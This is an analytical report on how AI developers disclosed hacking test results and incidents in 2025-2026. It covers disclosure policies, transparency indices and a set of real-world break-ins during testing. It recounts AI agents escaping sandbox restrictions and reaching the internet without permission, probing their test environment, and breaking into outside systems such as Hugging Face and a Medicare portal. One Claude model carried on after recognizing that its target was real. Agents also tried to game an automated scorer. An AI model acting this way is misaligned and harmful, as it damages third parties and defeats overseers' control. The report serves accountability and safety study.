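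Version 3.0 requires Risk Reports to cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. It does not require them to cover hacking, so that subject is left to the system cards. Williams and Freund note that the previous policy had at least named cyber operations as a capability under assessment, and that Anthropic did not explain why it removed the reference.

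Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview did cover it at length. The company published the card in spring 2026 but withheld the model from general release. Fortune (2026) reported that in early June access was still limited to trusted partners such as technology companies and banks, though Anthropic was adding another 150 organizations. The 2023 pledge required reports only for public releases, so Anthropic could have supplied the model to partners without a card and still kept its promise. It had good reasons to publish one anyway. Organizations without access still needed to know what the model could do to their software, and the company had to justify keeping a valuable product from most of its customers. But the public could not try the model, so people had to rely on the card and a few outside testers.

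Meanwhile, the US government was setting up a way to review models out of public view. In January 2025 President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed another creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The White House discussed the arrangement with the leading companies in August and kept the resulting framework private, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. This is close to the fallback in the Seoul text, with companies telling officials what they don't tell the public. It may well protect people from a dangerous release, but it doesn't let outsiders check a published hacking result.

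On 7 August, three days after that White House meeting, OpenAI published a warning about Astra, a model it had not released. It had run the tests over the previous few days and concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. By comparison, Anthropic's policy allows 30 days for an internal model. OpenAI had done something similar in June 2025, when it described its preparations for models approaching the High level in biology, but the Astra warning concerned a specific model and a higher level.

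OpenAI said it wanted to be transparent with the public and security specialists. It probably also had the Hugging Face break-in in mind, since that had happened only weeks earlier and OpenAI made a point of saying that Astra had played no part in it. The notice came 27 days before the first customers got the model, which gave defenders time to prepare.

The notice gave them little to prepare with, however. It contained no scores, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions for Critical was in question. Defenders would want to know, because a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software makes faster patching urgent, while one that can plan and run a whole attack also calls for better detection inside the network. OpenAI may not have known the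 answer on 7 August, after only a few days of testing, and waiting for one would have delayed the warning.

Google published in the opposite order, announcing the model first and releasing its long safety report about two weeks later. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on 13 October. Between the announcement and the report, thousands of Google employees already had Argon, and a first group of trusted cyber defenders was getting it through Google's Fairwind Program, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Google planned to give such defenders the version without cyber guardrails.

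Whether the report was late depends on what counts as a release. Google had restricted access because of Argon's hacking ability and was taking part in the government's voluntary review, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. If release means general availability, two weeks after an announcement is a short delay. But general availability is a weak standard when access is staged, because the first people to receive a model may get its most dangerous version. Google could have covered both stages by publishing a summary of the hacking results on 30 September and the full report later.

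The day before Google's announcement, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems, and that it created no new regulatory requirements. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Companies agree to monitor their models, including to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

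None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also sets no common auditor or testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The White House obtained a promise of public reports in 2023, with an exception for dangerous results, and a promise of auditors in 2026. An auditor with full access could discover a withheld hacking score, which a reader of a system card cannot do. But under the Accord, auditors judge whether the controls work and report their findings to the company's directors.

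### Did longer documents disclose more of what matters?

Safety documents have grown from the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues proposed to the 217 pages of Google's report on Argon, which accompanies a separate 14-page model card. Some of the growth was clearly worthwhile. Google added assessments of how far AI had automated its own research, of the risk of losing control over its models, and of the models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Google explained, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that managing such risks "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public". These assessments would have been unnecessary in a two-page card about a smile detector, but outsiders have no other way to learn how much of Google's research its models are doing.

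Readers learned less about hacking, which fills only a small part of the report. They also learned less wherever Google could choose the comparison. thezvi found that the report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins. The clearest case concerned flattery of users, and he does not list hacking among the examples. A longer document gives a company more opportunities to make such choices, and readers notice them only by checking the whole document against the earlier reports. thezvi also found the description of Google's safeguards vague, which he attributed to trade secrets.

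Part of the length comes from how companies now reach their verdicts. thezvi describes a trend at all the major developers towards "holistic assessments", like those OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that treats safety as a formality. Companies have good reason to assess models this way, since any single hacking test can become saturated or miss an important skill. But an overall judgment takes pages of argument, while a pass or fail on a fixed test takes one line, and the reader has to trust that the company did not leave out evidence against its judgment.

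The shortest documents of 2026 do not suggest that length is the problem either. OpenAI's brief notice about Astra told the public something important before the model was available, while the Accord, also brief, gave the public no results. Readers mostly lack small, specific details. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a card of at most two pages to include the model's version and the variation in its scores, but the headline hacking results for Opus 5, Argon and GPT-6 Cyber still did not identify the checkpoint tested. Naming the checkpoint, the token budget and the number of attempts for every hacking test in the Argon report would probably take less than a page.

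## How often are safety results missing, and whose?

Nobody seems to have counted how many frontier models were released without hacking test results. A count would need a list of every release, the date its safety document appeared, and the hacking tests it reported. Several projects score companies on transparency or safety in general, and one comparison looks directly at hacking tests, covering one model from each of seven companies in July 2025. Four of the companies reported testing for hacking ability, and only three published numbers.

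The general scores are better known, but they are easy to misread as a measure of missing safety results.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, so the term covers frontier models and many weaker ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies that make foundation models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators include whether a company discloses its training energy use, its whistleblower policy, and the risks it considered.

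In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently score each company on each indicator. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. They settle disagreements by discussion, then send the results to the company, which can correct them or disclose more. This last step raised the 2025 scores by almost ten points on average, so a company that replies can score noticeably higher.

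| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the latest result, a drop from 58 to 41, as a decline in transparency. Transparency may well have declined, but the drop is weak evidence of that because almost everything about the measurement changed at the same time.

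Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones. Some became harder to satisfy, so a company could publish the same information in both years and lose points. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

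The set of companies changed too. Four newcomers scored badly in 2025: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average for the other nine works out at about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. (The 2024 average also includes companies that dropped out, so even 58 and 49 aren't strictly comparable.)

The third change was in who prepared the reports. In 2024 every company prepared its own, and the average company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators in the process. In 2025 only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to prepare one, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. For six others, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers searched for public information themselves.

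Mistral and Meta had the two biggest falls. Mistral lost 37 points, more than two-thirds of its score, but part of that loss may come from the change of method, because it prepared its own report in 2024 and did not in 2025. Meta prepared its own report in both years and still lost 29 points, about half its score. Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same new indicators and lost between 2 and 6 points, and OpenAI lost 14, so stricter scoring alone seems unlikely to explain Meta's larger loss.

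There is also some direct evidence of companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but it did not publish them for its 2025 model. This is better evidence of a decline than the average because it compares the same company on the same items.

Scores vary widely between companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one. Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did except a reward programme for people who find flaws and a policy on keeping user data, and it also disclosed things that OpenAI did not.

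### How much of the index concerns risk?

Very little of the score depends on safety tests. Five of the 100 indicators form the group on risks:

- whether the company lists the risks it considered
- whether it tested for them before release and published the results at release
- whether it published the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests
- whether it named outside bodies that tested the model before release
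- whether it named the parties it contracted to evaluate risks

A few indicators elsewhere are also relevant, such as one on risk thresholds and one on the overlap between training data and test questions. None is specifically about hacking. In principle, a company could fail all five risk indicators, pass everything else, and match IBM's record score of 95.

Most of the secrecy concerns what goes into a model, mainly data and computing power. The average company satisfies only about nine of the 34 indicators in this area. That leaves a real gap in public knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a company withheld a hacking score. The companies at the top of the index also aren't the ones whose hacking results matter most. IBM's entry, for example, is Granite 3.3, which is not a frontier model.

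Wan and colleagues report that companies tend to publish the results of risk tests, but are weaker at describing their methods, involving outsiders, and providing the information needed to repeat a test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test material. If anything, the index suggests that results are published but hard to check, so the fall in the average is not evidence that hacking results disappeared between 2024 and 2025.

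A company sometimes has a good reason to score zero. To earn the point for repeatable risk tests, for example, it must publish its code and prompts. If it publishes those for a set of hacking exercises, the next generation of models may train on the exercises, which would make the test useless.

The 2025 edition appears to be the most recent, although a journal published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026.

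### Can software do the counting?

Each edition of the index takes a team of researchers many months. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to automate this work in *AI Transparency Atlas*, and scored 50 models for less than $3 in total.

Their software takes one topic at a time, such as a model's resistance to users who try to trick it, and searches the web for what the developer has published. Three language models read the search results and independently label the topic "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and the software uses the majority label. It then adds up the results using fixed weights that favour safety. Tests of the model's safety make up 25% of the total, and severe risks 20%, including 5% for hacking.

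The 50 models together lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 out of 200. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 on child safety. Big developers did much better than small ones. Mamirov and colleagues scored xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80%, and most providers below 60%.

xAI therefore placed near the top of one ranking and joint last in the other in the same month. This is partly because Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, a model from early 2025, while Mamirov and colleagues used the Grok 4.1 model card from 17 November. xAI had started publishing model cards between the two releases. The two projects also measure different things, since a third of the Stanford indicators concern the inputs to a model.

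But the method probably overrates some companies as well. The software measures how much a developer has written on a topic, so a long description of hacking tests could be labeled "Detailed" without giving the number of attempts, the token budget or the success rule. The vote among three language models can correct one model's reading mistake, but it can't make up for an incomplete search. All three read the same search results, so if the search misses a page, all three will mark the topic as absent.

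Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, but Wan and colleagues do. They built an AI agent to search for information on the six companies that had not prepared reports, and compared its findings with their own. On average, per company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. This suggests that counts made only by people overstate how much is missing. However, the agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts still had to check everything.

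The agent did best when the information was scattered over many pages. It did worst on the indicators about data and computing power, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the need to read a few documents in depth. Finding a hacking score and its test conditions in a 200-page system card is much more like that kind of in-depth reading. Developers make this harder by naming sections inconsistently. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the cards of five frontier models and 100 others, including 97 for usage information alone.

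### Which companies reported hacking tests in 2025?

The comparison most relevant to hacking is in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, in the edition that *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced on 17 July 2025. The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, read the published document for one leading model from each of seven companies. It recorded which dangerous abilities each company had tested for and how much the company reported.

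| Company and model | Hacking tests reported | Level of detail, as the Institute judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | 58 capture-the-flag tasks, the 39 Cybench challenges, 3 cyber ranges | High |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 tasks from an earlier published set, 50 newer challenges | High |
| OpenAI, o3 | 100 capture-the-flag tasks, 2 cyber range scenarios | Moderate |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Kinds of test named, no scores | Minimal |
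| DeepSeek, R1 | None | – |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None | – |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), GLM-4 | None | – |

Even the three companies that reported numbers gave incomplete results. The Institute found that all three compared their models with human performance in at least some biological and chemical weapons tests. For hacking, it found that Google and OpenAI compared their models with other AI models, but it recorded no comparison with either humans or other models from Anthropic. Anthropic also had no formal threshold for hacking at the time, so no hacking result could automatically trigger action.

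DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1 contained nothing on safety tests. About three of the 17 pages in Google's card covered hacking.

Seven models are too few to estimate how often safety results are missing in general. "Three in seven" describes these companies' chosen flagships, and counting every release that year, including minor updates, might give a very different proportion. The Institute's labels for level of detail are also judgments. It could record only what the companies had published, not which tests they had run.

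### Late, thin and absent cards

A table made in July also can't show when each document was published. If a result comes out six weeks late, readers deciding whether to adopt a model and defenders preparing for one don't have it when they need it. The table below adds rough timings for six 2025 releases, including two that the Institute's comparison did not cover.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Hacking results |
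|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Technical report at release, with nothing on safety tests | None |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | No card by mid-July, about five months later | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Brief model card after about three weeks, expanded later | Scores in the expanded card |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Model card at release | Tests named, no scores |
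| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card | None at release |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Model card after about six weeks | Scores in the card |

Google explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a preview. The Future of Life Institute records that Google planned to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family became generally available. The plan sensibly avoids rewriting a long report for every test version, but the public was already using the model, and calling it a preview doesn't deter people who want to misuse it.

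OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need its own system card because it was not a frontier model. This explanation has some merit, because two days later OpenAI released o3, a stronger model at reasoning, and published hacking results for it. If GPT-4.1 was worse at hacking than o3, those results gave a rough upper limit on its ability. But readers had to assume that the model better at reasoning was also better at hacking, even though OpenAI was selling GPT-4.1 largely on its skill at writing code. OpenAI could easily have confirmed this assumption in one line. It also ran a web page with updated safety results for nine models, but the page covered only harmful content, attempts to get round safeguards, hallucinations, and obedience to the right instructions, and left out hacking.

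xAI could not have used either explanation for Grok 4, which it launched as its flagship and sold to the public from the first day. Its card did eventually include hacking scores, so the company was able to produce them.

A simple count of missing cards would not distinguish late documents from thin ones. Meta published its Llama 4 card on time but included almost nothing about hacking. Google was late with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the Institute rated the results it eventually published as highly detailed. A count that checked only for a card on release day would favour Meta. A count made in July that ignored dates would favour Google, even though its results were not available to defenders who needed them in March.

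### The position in 2026

The latest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven independent experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The Institute averaged the grades.

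Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the overall grades. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The risk assessment grade is far more useful for studying missing results because it covers companies' tests for dangerous abilities, their elicitation, and the role of outsiders.

| Company | Risk assessment | Overall | Published safety framework | Answered the Institute's survey |
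|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | No | No |
| xAI | D- | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No | No |

The three companies that published hacking numbers in July 2025 had the three best grades for testing a year later. The overall grade can mislead a reader who uses it to guess whose test results are missing. xAI failed overall, partly because of how its products had behaved in public, but it did better on risk assessment than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both passed.

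Small differences in grade mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was 2.28 and a C+ normally starts at 2.3. The overall grade also includes things unrelated to test results. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

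The experts' comments are more informative than the letter grades. The experts found that Meta had done more internal and external testing than before, but had left out manipulation. One described "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including weak elicitation and no data on the automation of AI research. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral the same failing grade for risk assessment because, according to its full report, they offered little or nothing to assess.

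The risk assessment grade covers six indicators, so a company that published a hacking result for its newest model but nothing else would still get an F. A company with an F may also have run tests that it didn't publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful, and that relying on what they choose to disclose makes it hard to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one.

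China had no binding national rule that specifically addressed frontier risks or set out how to assess them. The Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators in other ways. Some safety information may therefore go to officials and not to the public. That could explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai haven't published theirs, but users outside China still can't see it. The explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, a French company that did as badly as DeepSeek on risk assessment.

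The experts also found that none of the companies had run a human uplift trial for the model under review, which is an experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none had an independent body check its tests. Only OpenAI disclosed when its external testing took place relative to its internal use of a model, and that testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". Even a company that publishes a complete card on release day may have let thousands of employees use the model for weeks before any outsider finished testing it.

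The other weakness is incomplete coverage. DeepSeek released V4 after the Institute had chosen its companies in April, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, appears in neither the Institute's index nor Stanford's. Both companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they can't withdraw a model if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested V4-Pro and other open models, and safeguards rarely hindered its testing. A hacking result for an open-weight model is most useful before release, when the developer can still decide not to release it.

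## Which hacking results and incidents became public only later?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into real computer systems during testing or training. The public learned of these break-ins between a few days and about four months later. In the cases with known dates, most of the delay was because the developer hadn't noticed the break-in.

These break-ins are hacking results as well as incidents, because they show what the models can do against real networks.

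| Case | Break-in | Developer found out | Affected party learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Noticed the attack itself; heard of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
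| Meta: real-world systems | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | By 26 August |
| Google: three companies | May | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | By late September |

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

On 16 July, Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

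On 19 July an alert flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the discovery on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public on 21 July.

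In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. More details came out over the following five weeks. OpenAI had initially attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that it planned to release the second model. A week later it clarified that this model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May.

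The most awkward facts came last. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that staff had noticed something wrong on several occasions before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
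- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and fixed what they had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios covered these missed warnings under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The public first heard of the 27 June alert 60 days later.

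OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It would be harsh to call the June alert a concealed incident, since nobody had identified a victim and a company can't publish every alert from its monitoring tools. But it is hard to give a single date for when the developer knew. Some employees knew in May that agents were escaping their restrictions, others knew in June, and the company dates its knowledge of the attack to 20 July.

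OpenAI's first statement was also wrong about the agents' motive. It said that they had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to ExploitGym, and most accounts have repeated this. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the transcripts and found that the agents already had a way to produce answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not obtained legitimately. OpenAI now agrees, and adds that the effort was pointless because its own version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got the answer. Preliminary accounts will sometimes be wrong like this, which seems acceptable in order to get one within a day, as long as the company corrects it.

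On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the attack. On 26 August it added that another model in Astra's family had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July. The two statements are compatible, and OpenAI may not have finished tracing the second episode by 7 August, but anyone assessing Astra would have wanted to know about it.

The August publications also reported that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. All its models together had therefore solved at most 78% of the test. The people who built the test suspect that some tasks are impossible, so a score of about 50% may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks. Forlini notes that the prompt OpenAI gave the agents is still missing. Without it, outsiders can't judge how far the instructions encouraged what followed.

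### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

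In mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing because of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI discovered that its agent had got into a Medicare portal in June. It emailed the government agency Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event and about four weeks after the discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's own account, describes a five-paragraph message to a public inbox, signed "Best".

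The government then added its own delay. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. It alerted the country's cyber security agency on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard only on the weekend before the announcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time. He called OpenAI's notification unacceptable and also wanted to know why the government's systems had not detected the agent in June.

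OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the matter as "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts. He accepted that this was a mistake.

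The reason for the delay is understandable but hard to reconcile with OpenAI's response in July, when it published preliminary findings on the Hugging Face attack one day after learning of its role. One difference is that the Australian incident was less severe, since the Medicare files held aggregate statistics. Another is that Hugging Face had already announced its attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed anything, so OpenAI could keep checking facts without outside pressure to notify the victim.

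Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify people at once, "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI had already alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours of finding another breach that affected the state. It now monitors models in training in real time. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so older cases may yet appear.

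### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic looked for breaches because OpenAI had announced one. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, it began checking 141,006 runs of its hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company notified the affected organizations and Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests, on Monday 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three victims, neither of which had noticed anything.

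All three incidents had the same cause. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the access was there. Each case involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognizing that the company was real.
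- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. It had considered early on that this might be a real attack, and talked itself out of the idea.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic sees these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, though it admits the line between the two isn't sharp. It withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims and promised a lightly redacted one for the Mythos 5 case. Redaction is reasonable here, since a full transcript would show others how to get into systems whose owners had only just heard of the problem.

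The search also led Irregular to tell OpenAI, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a misconfigured test. OpenAI disclosed this on 4 August, six days after hearing from Irregular, which is as long as Anthropic had taken. At the same time, it disclosed two unauthorized actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute.

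Anthropic described more incidents in October, after its first list, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026). In these incidents, models had exploited software weaknesses, submitted real web forms and got round limits on data and tools. Anthropic described the impact as limited and said that no customer data was involved.

Much less is known publicly about the other two companies. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta acknowledged that its models had also hacked real systems in testing before release. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during tests in May, and by late September Google had become at least the fourth developer to admit such a breach that year, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. During the roughly four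 months before the breach became public, Google may have been unaware of it, investigating it, or keeping quiet about it. There is no way to tell which without knowing when Google found out.

### Late detection and late disclosure

For the three cases with fuller dates, the delay divides as follows.

| Case | From break-in to discovery | From discovery to telling the affected party | From discovery to public knowledge |
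|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Anthropic: earliest breach | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days | 6 days |

The first column accounts for most of the time in every row. A promise to publish incidents promptly, or a legal deadline that starts when the company finds out, would have shortened the Medicare delay by several weeks and Anthropic's by less than a week. Anthropic lists measures that could have caught its incidents sooner, including monitoring the tests live and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

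Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its search, so it could presumably have run a similar one in April or May. It had no particular reason to, because it believed the tests were sealed off from the internet. This is a problem for anyone who relies on voluntary disclosure, because a developer that never searches its transcripts can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents.

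The second and third columns show that the companies differed in candour. Anthropic's victims were as unaware as the Australian government, and Anthropic contacted them within three days, before it understood everything that had happened. OpenAI took about four weeks. It was working through a large backlog of agent activity, which may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic's example suggests that OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August.

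One company's disclosure also led others to detect their own incidents, as happened at Anthropic after OpenAI's statement. On 22 July, Xbow, a firm whose agents test clients' security, also disclosed that its agent had broken into a system and stolen credentials during a lab test seven months earlier, after staff forgot to switch on the safeguards. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* includes the case. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had settled the matter privately, several of these breaches might still be unknown.

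### Could a careful reader have expected this?

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that the details of the breach would have been hard to predict, but that the ability was not surprising because several independent tests had already pointed to it. On ExploitBench, Mythos had once built a web browser attack that was more reliable than the best human attempts. Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Mythos 5 and Sol could both consistently take over the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, an attack the Institute estimated would take human experts several working days. Mythos and Sol were also far above the earlier trend on Epoch's own index, which combines hacking tests.

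Epoch's argument is convincing about ability, but it was made after the fact, and Epoch does not point to anyone who predicted such an attack. Much of the evidence came from outside testers, so someone who read only the developers' headline scores could easily have missed it.

A break-in also depends on whether the model will go outside its task. There was some evidence about this, but less. Epoch mentions a model that the Institute accidentally gave an impossible challenge. The model tried to get into the testing system itself and set off a security alert. OpenAI's agents behaved similarly when they were stuck. According to Ta Nea, OpenAI published a milder example on 20 July, in which an internal model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then posted its work publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to share the results over Slack. OpenAI published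 this example a week after the Hugging Face attack, and the Institute's finding that every model it tested sometimes cheated on hacking tests came out a day later.

Readers had least information about whether OpenAI would notice and intervene. On-call staff traced an alert to misbehaving agents and let the run continue, which readers could not have predicted from any ExploitGym score. Readers also could not look up the internal prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI has since described it as comparable in scale to Sol, so Sol's results were a rough guide to its ability. But OpenAI had trained the prototype to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits contributed to the attack.

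Epoch's argument also applies mainly to Hugging Face. Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super sophisticated". People who followed the field already knew that frontier models could do such things. Outsiders could not have guessed that tests Anthropic believed to be sealed had a live internet connection, and more hacking scores in the system card would not have revealed it.

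### Two leaks about unreleased models

In March 2026, drafts about Claude Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced the model. A leaked draft is poor evidence of what a model can do, since the company may still revise its claims and readers rarely get the test conditions behind them. Anthropic published a long system card on Mythos Preview that spring, so the leak probably revealed only information that would have become public anyway.

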